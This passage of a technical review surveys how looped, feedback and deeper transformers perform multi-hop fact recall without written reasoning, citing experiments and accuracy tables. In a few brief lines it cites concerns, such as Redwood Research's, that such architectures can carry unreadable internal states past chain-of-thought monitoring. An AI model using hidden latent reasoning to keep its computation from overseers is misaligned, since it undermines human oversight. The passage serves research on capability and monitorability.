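No one seems to have tested whether any of these designs can answer two-hop questions about stored facts without writing out the reasoning. Cai and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, but they trained their models to write out the reasoning before answering. The full-bandwidth transformer also wrote out its solutions to mathematics problems, typically using more than 200 tokens on GSM8K.

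Tang and Lu ran the closest test. They describe their design as a way to build back-patching into the model. They added 15 to 45 connections from upper layers to the lower layers of a later token, and tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with and without these connections. Both versions had about the same number of trained parameters and were tuned on the same data, so training alone can't explain the difference between them.

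One of their tasks was GSM8K with the written steps removed from the training data, so that the models had to answer directly. Another was parity, which asks whether a string of up to 70 digits contains an odd number of 1s. Qwen3 1.7B scored 53.8% on parity after ordinary tuning, close to guessing, and 100% with the connections. Tang and Lu reported gains of between 0.9% and over 10% on their benchmarks, which included GSM8K. However, the questions in all of these tasks supply the numbers to work with, so the results don't show whether feedback would help a model recall who Lennon's wife was.

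By default, the full-bandwidth transformer reads a prompt in one ordinary pass and uses feedback only for the tokens it writes. That pass produces the first token of the answer, so the feedback starts too late to help with "Yoko". The model can instead read the prompt a second time with feedback, which doubles the computation needed to read it. The top-layer state at "Imagine" then enters the bottom layer at "is", much as in back attention. The Feedback Transformer and Turbo Connection apply feedback to the prompt from the start, but they have to read it token by token or in groups.

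Wang and colleagues showed that feedback makes earlier results available to the lowest layers. They gave a model short program-like texts and tried to determine from the first layer's input at the final token whether a counter had reached its target. Accuracy was near chance with ordinary input and 99.6% with feedback from the preceding token. They caution that a model may not use the information available to it, and LLaMA 2 often seemed not to use the bridge entity even when it was present.

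### How a looped model can acquire the same path

A memory-saving method can create this kind of feedback in a looped transformer, which repeats its layers for each token. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If every loop has its own slot in the cache, each loop on a new token reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens, so no information passes from a late loop to an early one.

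Ten loops would then need ten slots for each token. Using five slots twice each halves the memory, an option that exists for the looped model Huginn. Loops 1 to 5 fill the five slots, and loops 6 to 10 overwrite them in the same order.

When the model processes the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 stored in slot 1, which is a state that has already been through five loops. After five more loops, loop 6 overwrites the new token's slot 1, and loop 1 on the following token can read the result. Over three tokens, the longest chain is 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 loops, although no token has gone through more than ten. With separate slots, the longest chain would have stayed at ten.

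A limit on the number of loops per token therefore doesn't limit the length of the whole chain. Redwood Research raises a similar concern about full-bandwidth transformers, which can carry unreadable states forward through an entire text.

A model may not make good use of this path. Training usually takes all tokens through loop 1 before any of them reaches loop 2, so loop 1 isn't trained to read late-loop states. The model processes a prompt in the same order when it reads the tokens in parallel, so the path becomes available only once the model starts to write. That is too late for the first token of an answer to a two-hop question, for which a looped model has to rely on the repeated layers themselves.

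## Looped layers: running the same block again

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, feeding the hidden states from each run into the next. Every run can use the facts stored in those layers, so if one run passes the layer that stores a fact before the model can use it, the fact is available again in the next run.

### The storage argument

A standard 12-layer model might store the fact about Lennon's marriage in layer 6 but not identify Lennon until layer 9. It could then answer the two-hop question only if one of layers 10 to 12 held a second copy of the fact.

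Training encourages that second copy only when the text uses the marriage as the second step of a combination, as in a sentence about the wife of the man who sang *Imagine*. A sentence that names both Lennon and his wife doesn't encourage it, because the copy in layer 6 is enough to predict that sentence. Many facts about less famous people may never appear in a combination. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem depth-local storage. It gets worse with longer chains, since a three-hop question may need a third copy in a still higher layer.

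In a looped transformer, one copy can serve every hop, because layer 6 runs again after the model has identified Lennon.

### The parts of a looped transformer

A looped transformer can have three parts. Opening layers turn the text into hidden states, a shared block then runs several times, and closing layers turn the final states into a prediction. Researchers also call these parts the prelude, the recurrent block and the coda, the names used for Huginn, the looped language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). The update rule is

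h(0) = opening(text)

h(r+1) = block(h(r)), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

prediction = closing(h(R))

Here h(r) stands for the hidden states of all tokens after r loops, and R is the loop count. The block has the same parameters in every loop. Some designs, including Huginn, also feed the input into the block again at each loop. The simplest designs have no opening or closing layers, so the block works directly on the token vectors.

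A looped model's effective depth is the number of layers a token passes through, counting each repeat. A model with two opening layers, a block of four layers run eight times, and two closing layers has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36, although it has the parameters of only eight layers.

Suppose the 12 layers of the Lennon example run twice as a shared block. In the first loop, attention brings "performer" to the word "Imagine", and by layer 9 the hidden state there represents Lennon. Layers 10 to 12 may copy this information to the word "is", but they don't contain the fact about his marriage. In the second loop, the state that represents Lennon enters at layer 1. Attention can combine Lennon and "spouse" at "is" before layer 6, which then adds Yoko Ono to the hidden state. Layers 7 to 12 turn this into a prediction.

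The second loop works only if layer 6 responds to Lennon when he is represented by a state from the top layer instead of an input word.

### Universal Transformers

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues introduced the design in *Universal Transformers* (2018). Their model repeats an attention step and a transition step, with the same parameters each time. Before each repetition, it adds a vector that marks the word's position and the loop number.

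They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of questions about short stories. Some questions require two or three facts from the story. A single model trained on all 20 kinds answered 0.29% of questions incorrectly, compared with 22.1% for a standard transformer. The standard transformer overfitted at every size they tried. They ran each looped model ten times and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. The stories supply all the facts, so bAbI doesn't test whether a model can recall them.

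The best version also learned when to stop processing each word. At each loop it computes a halting probability for every word, and a word that has halted keeps its state while the others continue. Words went through 2.3 loops on average when a question needed one fact, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 when it needed three.

Many later designs dropped learned halting, as *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports one reason to do so. A Universal Transformer hardly increased its number of loops on problems that needed more steps than those in training. Its accuracy at determining whether one point in a network could be reached from another fell to chance at eight or more hops.

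### Sharing weights between lower and upper layers

The storage argument comes largely from Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments on grokked transformers. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and used them to create 40,000 random facts. Their eight-layer model learned every fact individually, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop training question. A model that can combine the facts in this 5% shows systematic generalization.

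Even with familiar facts, the model took a long time to learn new combinations. After about 14,000 steps it had fitted its training data but still got fewer than one in ten new questions right. It needed roughly 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing two ways to fit the training data. A model that memorizes everything has to store 40,000 facts and, in this experiment, 273,600 answers to two-hop questions. A model that takes two hops needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The model memorizes first, but training also pushes its parameters towards smaller values, which slowly favours the solution that stores less. That solution has no second copy of the set-aside facts, which explains why the model never combined them.

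A second task supports this explanation. The model learned the ages and other attributes of invented people and had to identify which of two people was older. Here a standard transformer did learn to use facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. It can look up both ages at once in its lower layers and compare them in higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Its failure on two-hop questions therefore doesn't come from a general inability to use facts learned only individually.

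Wang and colleagues then gave the upper four layers the same parameters as the lower four, so the model runs one four-layer block twice, with the same amount of computation as before and half the layer parameters. This model did begin to combine set-aside facts, though much later than it learned to combine familiar ones. The paper shows its progress only as a curve and doesn't give a final accuracy.

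Zhang and colleagues made the same change in 2026 and reported accuracy for each kind of question. They used a GPT-2-style transformer and a Llama-style one, and included both invented facts and English sentences based on Wikidata5M, a collection of facts about real entities. All the models in the table share weights between their lower four and upper four layers, and the figures are percentages.

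| Model and data | Both facts familiar | Only first fact set aside | Only second fact set aside | Both set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT style, invented facts | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama style, invented facts | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT style, Wikidata text | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama style, Wikidata text | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The last two columns matter most, because the standard eight-layer model stayed near chance on both. Running the same layers a second time let the model answer most of these questions, but it still failed on between 16% and 46% of those with two set-aside facts.

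Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely the lower layers' output for the bridge entity resembles its token embedding. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.35 in the standard model and 0.68 in the looped one, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Because the looped model's upper layers have the same parameters as its lower ones, training pushes the model towards intermediate states that the lower layers can process.

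### Three stages of learning

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied how this ability develops. They built a dataset the same size as Wang's, with 40,000 facts, 5% of them set aside, and 273,600 two-hop training questions. The test had 3,000 new questions about familiar facts and nearly 2,000 about set-aside facts. Their block had four layers, with 768 numbers in each hidden state, and they trained separate models with one, two, four and eight loops.

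With one loop, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it never learned to combine set-aside facts. With two loops, accuracy on these facts levelled off after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four loops after about 2,000. The four-loop model also reached that point in fewer hours, although each pass took longer. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers run twice, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

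The team tracked changes inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate hidden state to show which token it would predict. The looped model went through three stages. At first it answered training questions correctly, but the bridge entity did not reliably appear in any hidden state, so the model had memorized the answers. Later the bridge entity appeared, and the model could answer new questions about familiar facts. It started to combine set-aside facts only once it got nearly all of those new questions right. The eight-layer transformer went through only the first two stages.

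In a causal test, Kohli and colleagues corrupted the first half of a question, restored the original hidden state at one layer and measured how far the right answer recovered. In the looped model, restoring the state at any layer of the first loop helped. In the standard model, the bridge entity from set-aside facts appeared only from layer 7 of 8, compared with about layer 5 for familiar facts. Wang and colleagues had found it at layer 5 in both cases. Kohli's standard model also completed the first hop very late, so the missing second copy may not be the only reason it failed.

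### More hops than in training

The team next tested whether a model could follow longer chains than it had seen in training if they ran its block more times. In an early version of this test, models trained on up to 40 hops answered questions with 80, but they relied on the last few relations, which were often enough to guess the answer in that dataset. The researchers discovered this shortcut by swapping hidden states between questions.

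They replaced it with 200 entities and 10 relations, in which each relation gives every entity a different target. Two chains that follow the same relations from different starting points therefore always end at different entities, so a model has to follow the chain from its beginning. Training started with single facts and two-hop questions. Each time the model answered 95% of new questions of the current length correctly, the team added questions one hop longer.

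The six-loop model learned chains of up to 13 hops this way, and the eight-loop model up to 16. Neither could handle much longer chains with the same number of loops as in training, but with more loops the six-loop model reached 17 hops and the eight-loop model 24. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not benefit from extra loops.

The eight-loop model had also trained on longer chains, so Kohli and colleagues ran another comparison in which training stopped at 12 hops for every model. The six-loop model then reached 14 hops. The eight-loop model reached 19, as did a model trained with a loop count that varied randomly between two and eight. When training could continue to longer chains, the varying loop count gave the best results. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth, and they never solved chains longer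 than those they were trained on.

The eight-loop model learned 16-hop questions, so its four layers must have handled two hops per loop on average. They could do this by storing facts at two depths, or by treating some pairs of relations as a single step, which is feasible because there are only ten relations.

The model with a varying loop count needed over 1.3 million training updates to master chains of up to four hops, then relatively few more to reach 19 hops. Success also depended on the block's starting parameters. The team set some of them to zero, so that each loop initially left the hidden states unchanged. With the usual random starting values, results varied widely across five runs of the five-loop model, and in some runs extra loops didn't help or made the answers worse.

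### Too many loops

Adding loops helps only up to a point. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the right answer's score was ahead of the next best token's. This lead grew with each loop, peaked and then shrank, on both easy and hard questions. The peak was lower on longer chains, so a smaller drop could erase the lead. For the model with a varying loop count, running more than 15 loops brought no further gain in accuracy on long chains.

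They call this overthinking. A plausible cause is that training only scored predictions made after at most eight loops, so the block was never trained to preserve a right answer for longer. Varying the loop count slowed the decline. Feeding the question into the block again at each loop, which others had used against the same problem, did not solve it.

A model therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Huginn can stop when its prediction hardly changes from one loop to the next. In Kohli's models this rule often ended the process too early, because the prediction can stay much the same for a while when the model is still uncertain. Their own rule has two conditions:

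KL(p(t) ‖ p(t−1)) < 0.01 and H(p(t)) < 3.00

p(t) is the model's probability distribution over possible answers after loop t. KL measures how much the distribution has changed since the previous loop, and H is its entropy, which measures uncertainty. With both conditions, the number of loops tracked the number of hops more closely, and accuracy improved. The entropy limit of 3.00 is loose. If it uses natural logarithms, as is common, it equals the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, in a vocabulary of little more than 200. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would probably need a different threshold.

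### A bridge entity in the wrong form

Fu and colleagues set a harder test, which a plain looped transformer largely failed. They built two collections, each with 500 invented entities and 5,000 facts. The collections use the same 50 relations but have no entities in common. The model learned all 10,000 facts individually, along with 10,000 two-hop questions about the first collection. It saw no two-hop questions about the second, so none of that collection's entities had served as the bridge between two facts during training.

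The model runs its block twice. Its output step also works after the first loop, so the team could measure accuracy after each loop. The table gives these accuracies in percent after 3,000 passes through the training data.

| Questions | After loop 1 | After loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Two-hop questions from training | 8.8 | 100.0 |
| New two-hop questions, first collection | 0.9 | 71.1 |
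| Two-hop questions, second collection | 0.0 | 8.3 |

The trained model can recall any single fact after one loop, so the block contains everything either hop requires. It can answer two-hop questions only after the second loop, even the ones it was trained on. Early in training, however, it could answer nearly all the training questions after one loop, which means it had memorized them. Its accuracy on new questions rose as it lost this ability.

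The first hop also succeeded. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both collections. But in the second collection, the second loop usually failed to find the answer, even though the same block can recall the fact when the bridge entity appears as a word.

The difference lies in the form of the hidden state. Its cosine similarity to the bridge entity's token embedding was 0.33 in the first collection and 0.27 in the second. Decoding can still be perfect at these values, because the output step only picks the token that fits best, and the state can be much less similar to every other token's embedding. At a similarity of 0.33, only about a tenth of the vector's squared length lies in the direction of the embedding. The second loop also has to process the other nine tenths, and it rarely received similar input when it learned the single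 facts.

Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without any further training. Between the loops, they changed the hidden state at the one position where the bridge entity should be:

h → (1 − α)·h + α·norm(E(b))

Here b is the token that the logit lens ranks highest, E(b) is its embedding, norm adjusts the embedding's length, and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers used the model's own best guess, so they did not have to know the right bridge entity. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second collection rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, accuracy approached 100% in both collections.

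This is strong evidence that the model had both facts and that the second hop failed because of what the first loop passed on. It doesn't show which part of the change matters most. At α = 0.5, the formula adds the clean embedding but also halves everything else in the hidden state, so the gain may come partly from removing interference. The experimenters also chose the right position in advance, whereas a practical model would have to choose it itself.

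### Passing on a word and a state

DiscoLoop builds this correction into the model and applies it at every position. After each loop except the last, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is at that position. It then averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities, and adds the result to the hidden state:

next input = h + α·norm( Σ p(v)·E(v) )

The sum is almost exactly Lennon's embedding if the model gives him nearly all the probability, and a mixture of several people's embeddings if it spreads the probability among them. The original state h also continues into the next loop, so the model keeps information that the word alone doesn't express. The strength α can be fixed, or the model can learn to set it separately for each position, which adds one vector and one number to its parameters.

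On the two collections, DiscoLoop got nearly all two-hop questions right, including those about entities that had never served as a bridge. Most of the improvement came suddenly, around the 500th pass through the data. The plain looped model ended at about 70% on the first collection and below 10% on the second. A standard transformer with the same computation and twice as many layer parameters stayed below 20% on the first and near zero on the second.

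The team also wrote the facts and questions in English, in two forms. "Finley's teacher's wife is" names the relations in the order the model needs them, and "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?" reverses them. DiscoLoop scored nearly 100% on the first collection and about 95% on the second. The plain looped model reached about 90% on the first but did badly on the second, especially with the reversed order.

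With three loops and three-hop questions, DiscoLoop still answered about 65% of the second collection correctly, while both other models stayed near zero. A poorly aligned state causes more damage in a longer chain because the model has to pass on an entity twice.

Zhang and Chen's Baton rests on the same idea, and their plain looped model had also failed on new bridge entities.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the looped models of Kohli and Zhang could combine set-aside facts because of how those facts were chosen. In the single network that Wang, Zhang and Kohli used, each entity has 20 facts, of which on average only one was set aside. Almost every entity had therefore served as a bridge in training through its other facts, and the model had learned to pass it on in a usable form. The cosine similarity of 0.68 in Zhang's looped model, about twice the value in Fu's, fits this explanation.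 But Kohli's training set was about 16 times as large as Fu's and contained seven two-hop questions for each familiar fact, compared with two in Fu's. Wang and colleagues had found that a higher ratio speeds up generalization, so the extra training questions may account for some of the difference.

### From invented facts to language models

Nearly all of these results come from small models that researchers trained from scratch on a closed set of facts. The researchers therefore know exactly which combinations a model has seen, but the task also differs from ordinary language modelling in several ways.

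The models trained on the same facts hundreds or thousands of times, and in the experiments of Wang, Zhang and Kohli the two-hop questions far outnumbered the facts. A language model's training data may include a rare fact only a few times and never combine it with another. Kohli's models also learned to predict only the final answer, not every token, a difference that mattered for Baton.

In most of these experiments, each entity is a single token. Real names often span several tokens, which could be a problem for DiscoLoop in particular. At "Imagine", the most probable next token for the first hop might be "John", whose embedding doesn't distinguish Lennon from any other John. The hidden state could carry the rest of the name, since Wang and colleagues found that a standard transformer's state at the bridge position also contained the second token of a two-token name. But the second loop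 would again receive that information in the form it handles poorly.

Fu and colleagues trained three language models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text and mathematics. Each model ran its layers four times. On seven general benchmarks, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5%, compared with 49.3% for a plain looped model and 49.8% for PonderLM, an earlier design that passes on only the averaged embeddings. The gain is small and comes from one training run per design. None of the benchmarks tests two-hop recall, so it is not known whether the better scores are related to the bridge entity.

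Some evidence comes from looped models trained on ordinary text. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, gave two Ouro models short lists of facts about people, boxes and colours. Between the first and third loops, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 58% to 94% in the smaller model and from 65% to 99.5% in the larger. Giving the first loop's attention the queries from the third loop repaired most of the first loop's errors on these lists. On natural questions, this worked much less well in the larger model and not at all in the smaller. In both tests the prompt supplied the facts, and attention can reach facts in the prompt from any layer, so the gains don't show that looping gives a pretrained model a second chance to use a fact stored in its parameters.

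## Adding more distinct layers

A standard 32-layer transformer could, in principle, learn to do whatever a four-layer block run eight times does, because the looped block computes the same thing as a 32-layer stack in which every group of four layers has the same parameters. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this fact to extend its results about looped models to standard ones. Looping may be a more efficient way to add depth, but the simplest remedy for a model with too few layers is to build it with more. How well this works depends on how many layers each extra hop takes and on whether training teaches the model to use the added layers.

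### Eight hops in five layers

A chain of eight lookups seems to need at least eight layers, since each lookup depends on the one before. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that far fewer can be enough when the text itself contains the links. Their task uses strings of letters such as "baebcabebdea". The last letter is a, and the previous a was followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The b before that one was followed by c, so the second hop leads to c. A transformer can follow k such hops with

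L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Doubling the number of hops adds only one layer.

This is possible because each layer processes every position in the text at the same time. Suppose a text says that Ann's teacher is Bob, Bob's is Cal, and so on through Dan, Eve, Fay, Gus and Hal to Ian. The model has to find who is eight steps up from Ann. The first two layers find each person's teacher and put the teacher's name in that person's entry. For each entry, every later layer looks up the person named there and copies in the name from that person's entry.

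| After layer | Steps covered | Ann's entry | Eve's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Bob | Fay |
| 3 | 2 | Cal | Gus |
| 4 | 4 | Eve | Ian |
| 5 | 8 | Ian | (end of chain) |

When Ann's entry reaches Eve, Eve's entry has already reached Ian, so one more lookup covers the last four steps at once. Language models can only attend to earlier text, so in this simple form each fact has to come after the one it points to. Every hop in Sanford's task also leads backwards.

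Transformers can learn the doubling scheme through training. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight and six for sixteen, and the attention patterns resembled the doubling scheme. However, these models were trained only on this task.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a similar result for a harder problem, whether any path connects two points in a network. Their construction also doubles the distance it covers:

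path(i, j, 2m) is true if, for some k, path(i, k, m) and path(k, j, m) are both true

Here path(i, j, m) means that j can be reached from i in at most m steps. Each doubling of m takes two layers and the rest of the procedure takes 18, so 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points, and 80 are enough for about 2.1 billion. But the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or over two million tokens for 128 points. It also needs some tokens to attend to later ones, which standard language models don't allow. The figures show what depth permits, but they are a poor guide to what a real model can do.

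Merrill and Sabharwal also trained standard transformers to track the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Tracking a series twice as long took about 4.8 more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it track only about seven more shuffles. They kept the best of several training runs at each size, so a typical run would do worse, but adding depth still helped more than adding width for this kind of problem.

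### When the facts are in the parameters

The doubling method works because the text has an entry for each intermediate person, where the model can look up later links before the chain reaches that person. "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" has no entry for Lennon, so the model can't look up his wife until it has identified him as the performer.

It could save a step only by combining the relations in advance and treating "spouse of the performer" as a single relation. It would then need to store the answers for the combined relation too. With 20 relations, there are 400 combinations of two and 160,000 combinations of four.

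Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, derived a lower bound on depth from this difficulty. In a question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the model reads the relations before it knows whom they apply to. For some sets of relations, the number of different results that k relations can produce together grows exponentially with k. The last few words of the question can take in only a limited amount of information about those relations at each layer. This gives

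L ≥ k / (8·p·d·H)

where p is the number of bits per number, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads. If the width stays the same, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of hops, not to its logarithm.

The proof assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question. Yao and colleagues think this is reasonable but leave open whether the result holds without it. The bound is also very loose. For GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, it would require a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. The bound suggests how depth must grow as the number of hops becomes very large, but it puts no real constraint on questions with two, three or four hops.

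### How many layers and how many examples

The same paper's experiments are more informative. Yao and colleagues invented people in five groups and linked each person to people in the next group through relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the facts and a sample of the possible questions, then tested them on other questions, which the models had to answer immediately.

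Models with 12 layers learned to answer questions with up to four hops almost perfectly, but only with a great many training examples. The table gives the smallest training set, among the sizes tested, that brought accuracy above 80%, with its share of all possible questions in brackets.

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) |
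| 3 | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) |
| 4 | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

In the larger version, each extra hop required ten times as many training questions. These made up a smaller share of all possible questions, so the models were generalizing rather than only memorizing. But accuracy improved late, and was still only 6.3% after training on a million four-hop questions.

Most of this data is needed because the relations can be combined in so many ways. When the first two relations were the same in every four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough. Models that first trained on 132,000 easier questions, starting with two-hop and moving on to three-hop, also needed only 100,000 four-hop questions. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain so many combinations of the same facts, let alone in order of difficulty.

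Yao and colleagues then varied the number of layers, using the smaller version and the amounts of training data that had been enough for 12 layers. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 96 | 55 | 38 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

To get above 90%, the models needed three, four and five layers, which is one more layer for each additional hop. This fits the idea that depth must grow in proportion to the number of hops, but three data points are too few to rule out slower growth. Sanford's formula for links in the text would give three, three and four layers. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

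An experiment on the 12-layer model gives stronger evidence against doubling. The team replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a question that differed in a single bridge entity. When the first bridge entity differed, the swap changed the answer most in the first layer. For the second, it mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and for later entities it took effect in higher layers, so the model was looking up one fact after another.

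The experiment also avoids much of the storage problem that motivates looping. All questions start in the first group, so facts about people in the second group are needed only for the second hop, and the model can keep each fact at one depth. In real text and in Kohli and colleagues' experiments, any fact can come at any point in a chain. The ordinary transformers in those experiments learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth.

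### Large models without written reasoning

Current large models have dozens of layers, but even the best model in Greenblatt's tests failed on most three-hop questions.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) have since tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. One set of questions chains up to six facts from Wikidata, as in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" To limit guessing, they removed chains with a direct link between entities that were not neighbours in the chain. They counted a question only if the model could answer each of its steps separately.

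In a second version, the prompt supplied the facts and gave every entity an invented name, so the model could not answer from memory. It also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations. A model that picked one of the 17 endpoints at random would be right about 6% of the time.

Detkov and colleagues report detailed results for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. When a question needed two facts from memory, accuracy was between 37% and 64%, and with four or more, it was 12% or less. When the facts were in the prompt, all three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. Kimi's accuracy then fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, while the other two models were at chance by six hops.

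The same model can thus follow two hops perfectly in a prompt and fail on about half of them from memory, so a general shortage of layers can't explain the gap. The gap could arise because the upper layers lack some of the facts, or because the bridge entity is in a form that the second lookup can't use. Too few layers can't explain the decline in the prompt version either, since six hops need only four layers by Sanford's formula. The models evidently haven't learned the doubling method, or don't apply it reliably to ordinary sentences.

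When the prompt contained the real names, accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71%, compared with 2% to 6% from memory alone. Accuracy was higher with memory and the prompt together than with either alone, though real names may also have made some decoys easier to reject.

The models did much worse on a list of links among 50 to 60 labelled points. They could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away is harder than following one chain, because the model also has to rule out points linked directly to the start.

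Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years, then says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of one of the later three. Guessing would be right a third of the time. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Models of this size commonly have about 32 layers, which should be plenty for two hops.

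Accuracy also depends heavily on what the bridge entity is. In a test designed to exclude shortcuts, Yang and colleagues found that the best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. A model has the same depth for both, but text about countries probably combines their facts far more often, so training would be more likely to make those facts available for a second hop.

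Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this more directly by tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine two facts without writing anything first if the facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt. Otherwise, they failed completely to combine facts learned through tuning, a result the team also describes in *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, did no better than Llama 3 8B.

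### Depth and the length of tasks

Besides counting hops, researchers have measured reasoning by estimating the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete without a chain of thought. In *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a member of the team behind one such study reports the team's estimate that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double this length.

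If this held over a wide range, a model with twice as many layers could handle tasks about six times as long (2 to the power of log 2 / log 1.3, or about 6.2). To double the length of the tasks it could handle, a 32-layer model would need about 10 more layers, and an 80-layer model about 24. Adding layers would help a lot, but less than in the logarithmic theory, where each doubling takes the same number of extra layers however deep the model already is. The comparison is loose, because a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily have twice as many steps.

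According to the post, the experiments on open models had several confounders, and the team is not very confident in the exact number. The post doesn't name the confounders, but they probably include width and training data, since deeper models are usually wider and often trained on more or better data. An estimate based on differences between released models could therefore include gains that don't come from depth. Isolating the effect of depth would require models that differ only in their number of layers.

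### Whether deeper models take more steps

Depth does seem to matter for general performance. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones scored higher on standard benchmarks, even after controlling for other factors related to size. But when they looked inside large models, they found no evidence that the extra layers perform extra reasoning steps.

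Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and measured how much this changed the contributions of later layers. Skipping a layer in the lower half changed them considerably. Layers in the upper half mattered just as much for predicting the next word, but they had little effect on one another and almost none on the processing of later words. The researchers conclude that the upper half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next word and doesn't build on earlier results. This fits the results of Biran and colleagues, whose model of the same size reached its right answers, on average, in the lower half of its layers.

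To see whether harder questions use higher layers, they calculated a depth score:

D = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) measures how strongly layer l affects the processing of later tokens, so D is the average height of the layers that matter. The experiment used 20 random questions for each number of hops from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions, and 20 for each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. If a model ran later hops in higher layers, D should rise with the number of hops, but it stayed about the same.

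This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Random questions can include some that the model can't answer, and on those it may never complete a third hop for the score to detect. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss a final lookup that affects just the next word.

In another test, the team tried to use linear formulas to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. The larger model therefore seems to spread the same computation over more layers. If it used its extra layers for new steps, its upper layers should have had no good match in the smaller model.

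Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define "effective depth" as the point up to which layers still do substantial new work. One of their measures places this point where layers stop erasing information from the hidden state and start strengthening what is already there. This happened mostly around layers 16 to 20 of 28 in the smallest models and around layers 42 to 46 of 64 in the largest. Neither harder problems nor training to write long chains of thought moved the point to a later layer.

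These numbers are part of the reply to Csordás. The share of layers that do new work hardly changed, but their number more than doubled, which leaves more room for a second or third lookup. The size of the unused part is also uncertain. Two other measures usually placed the change much later, 75% to 97% of the way through the model's layers. In one small model, one of these measures put it at layer 20 on a test of everyday language and at layer 1 on school mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

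Csordás and colleagues also found evidence that the problem isn't inherent in the transformer. The smaller models they trained from scratch on mathematics problems all used more layers for later steps of the calculation. The effect was strongest in a model that shares parameters between layers. Tuning an already trained Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly didn't produce this effect. Yao's models, which learned from large numbers of multi-hop questions, also used successive layers for successive hops. Transformers can therefore learn to use depth this way, but ordinary pretraining seems to teach this only to a limited extent.

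### Copying layers into a finished model

Developers can also deepen a trained model by inserting copies of some of its layers and training it further. Before that training, a copied block does exactly what a second run of the original block would do. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, running some middle layers a second time nearly doubled a tuned model's accuracy on long programs, so this result gives some idea of what copying could achieve, though it doesn't indicate what copying could do for recalling stored facts.

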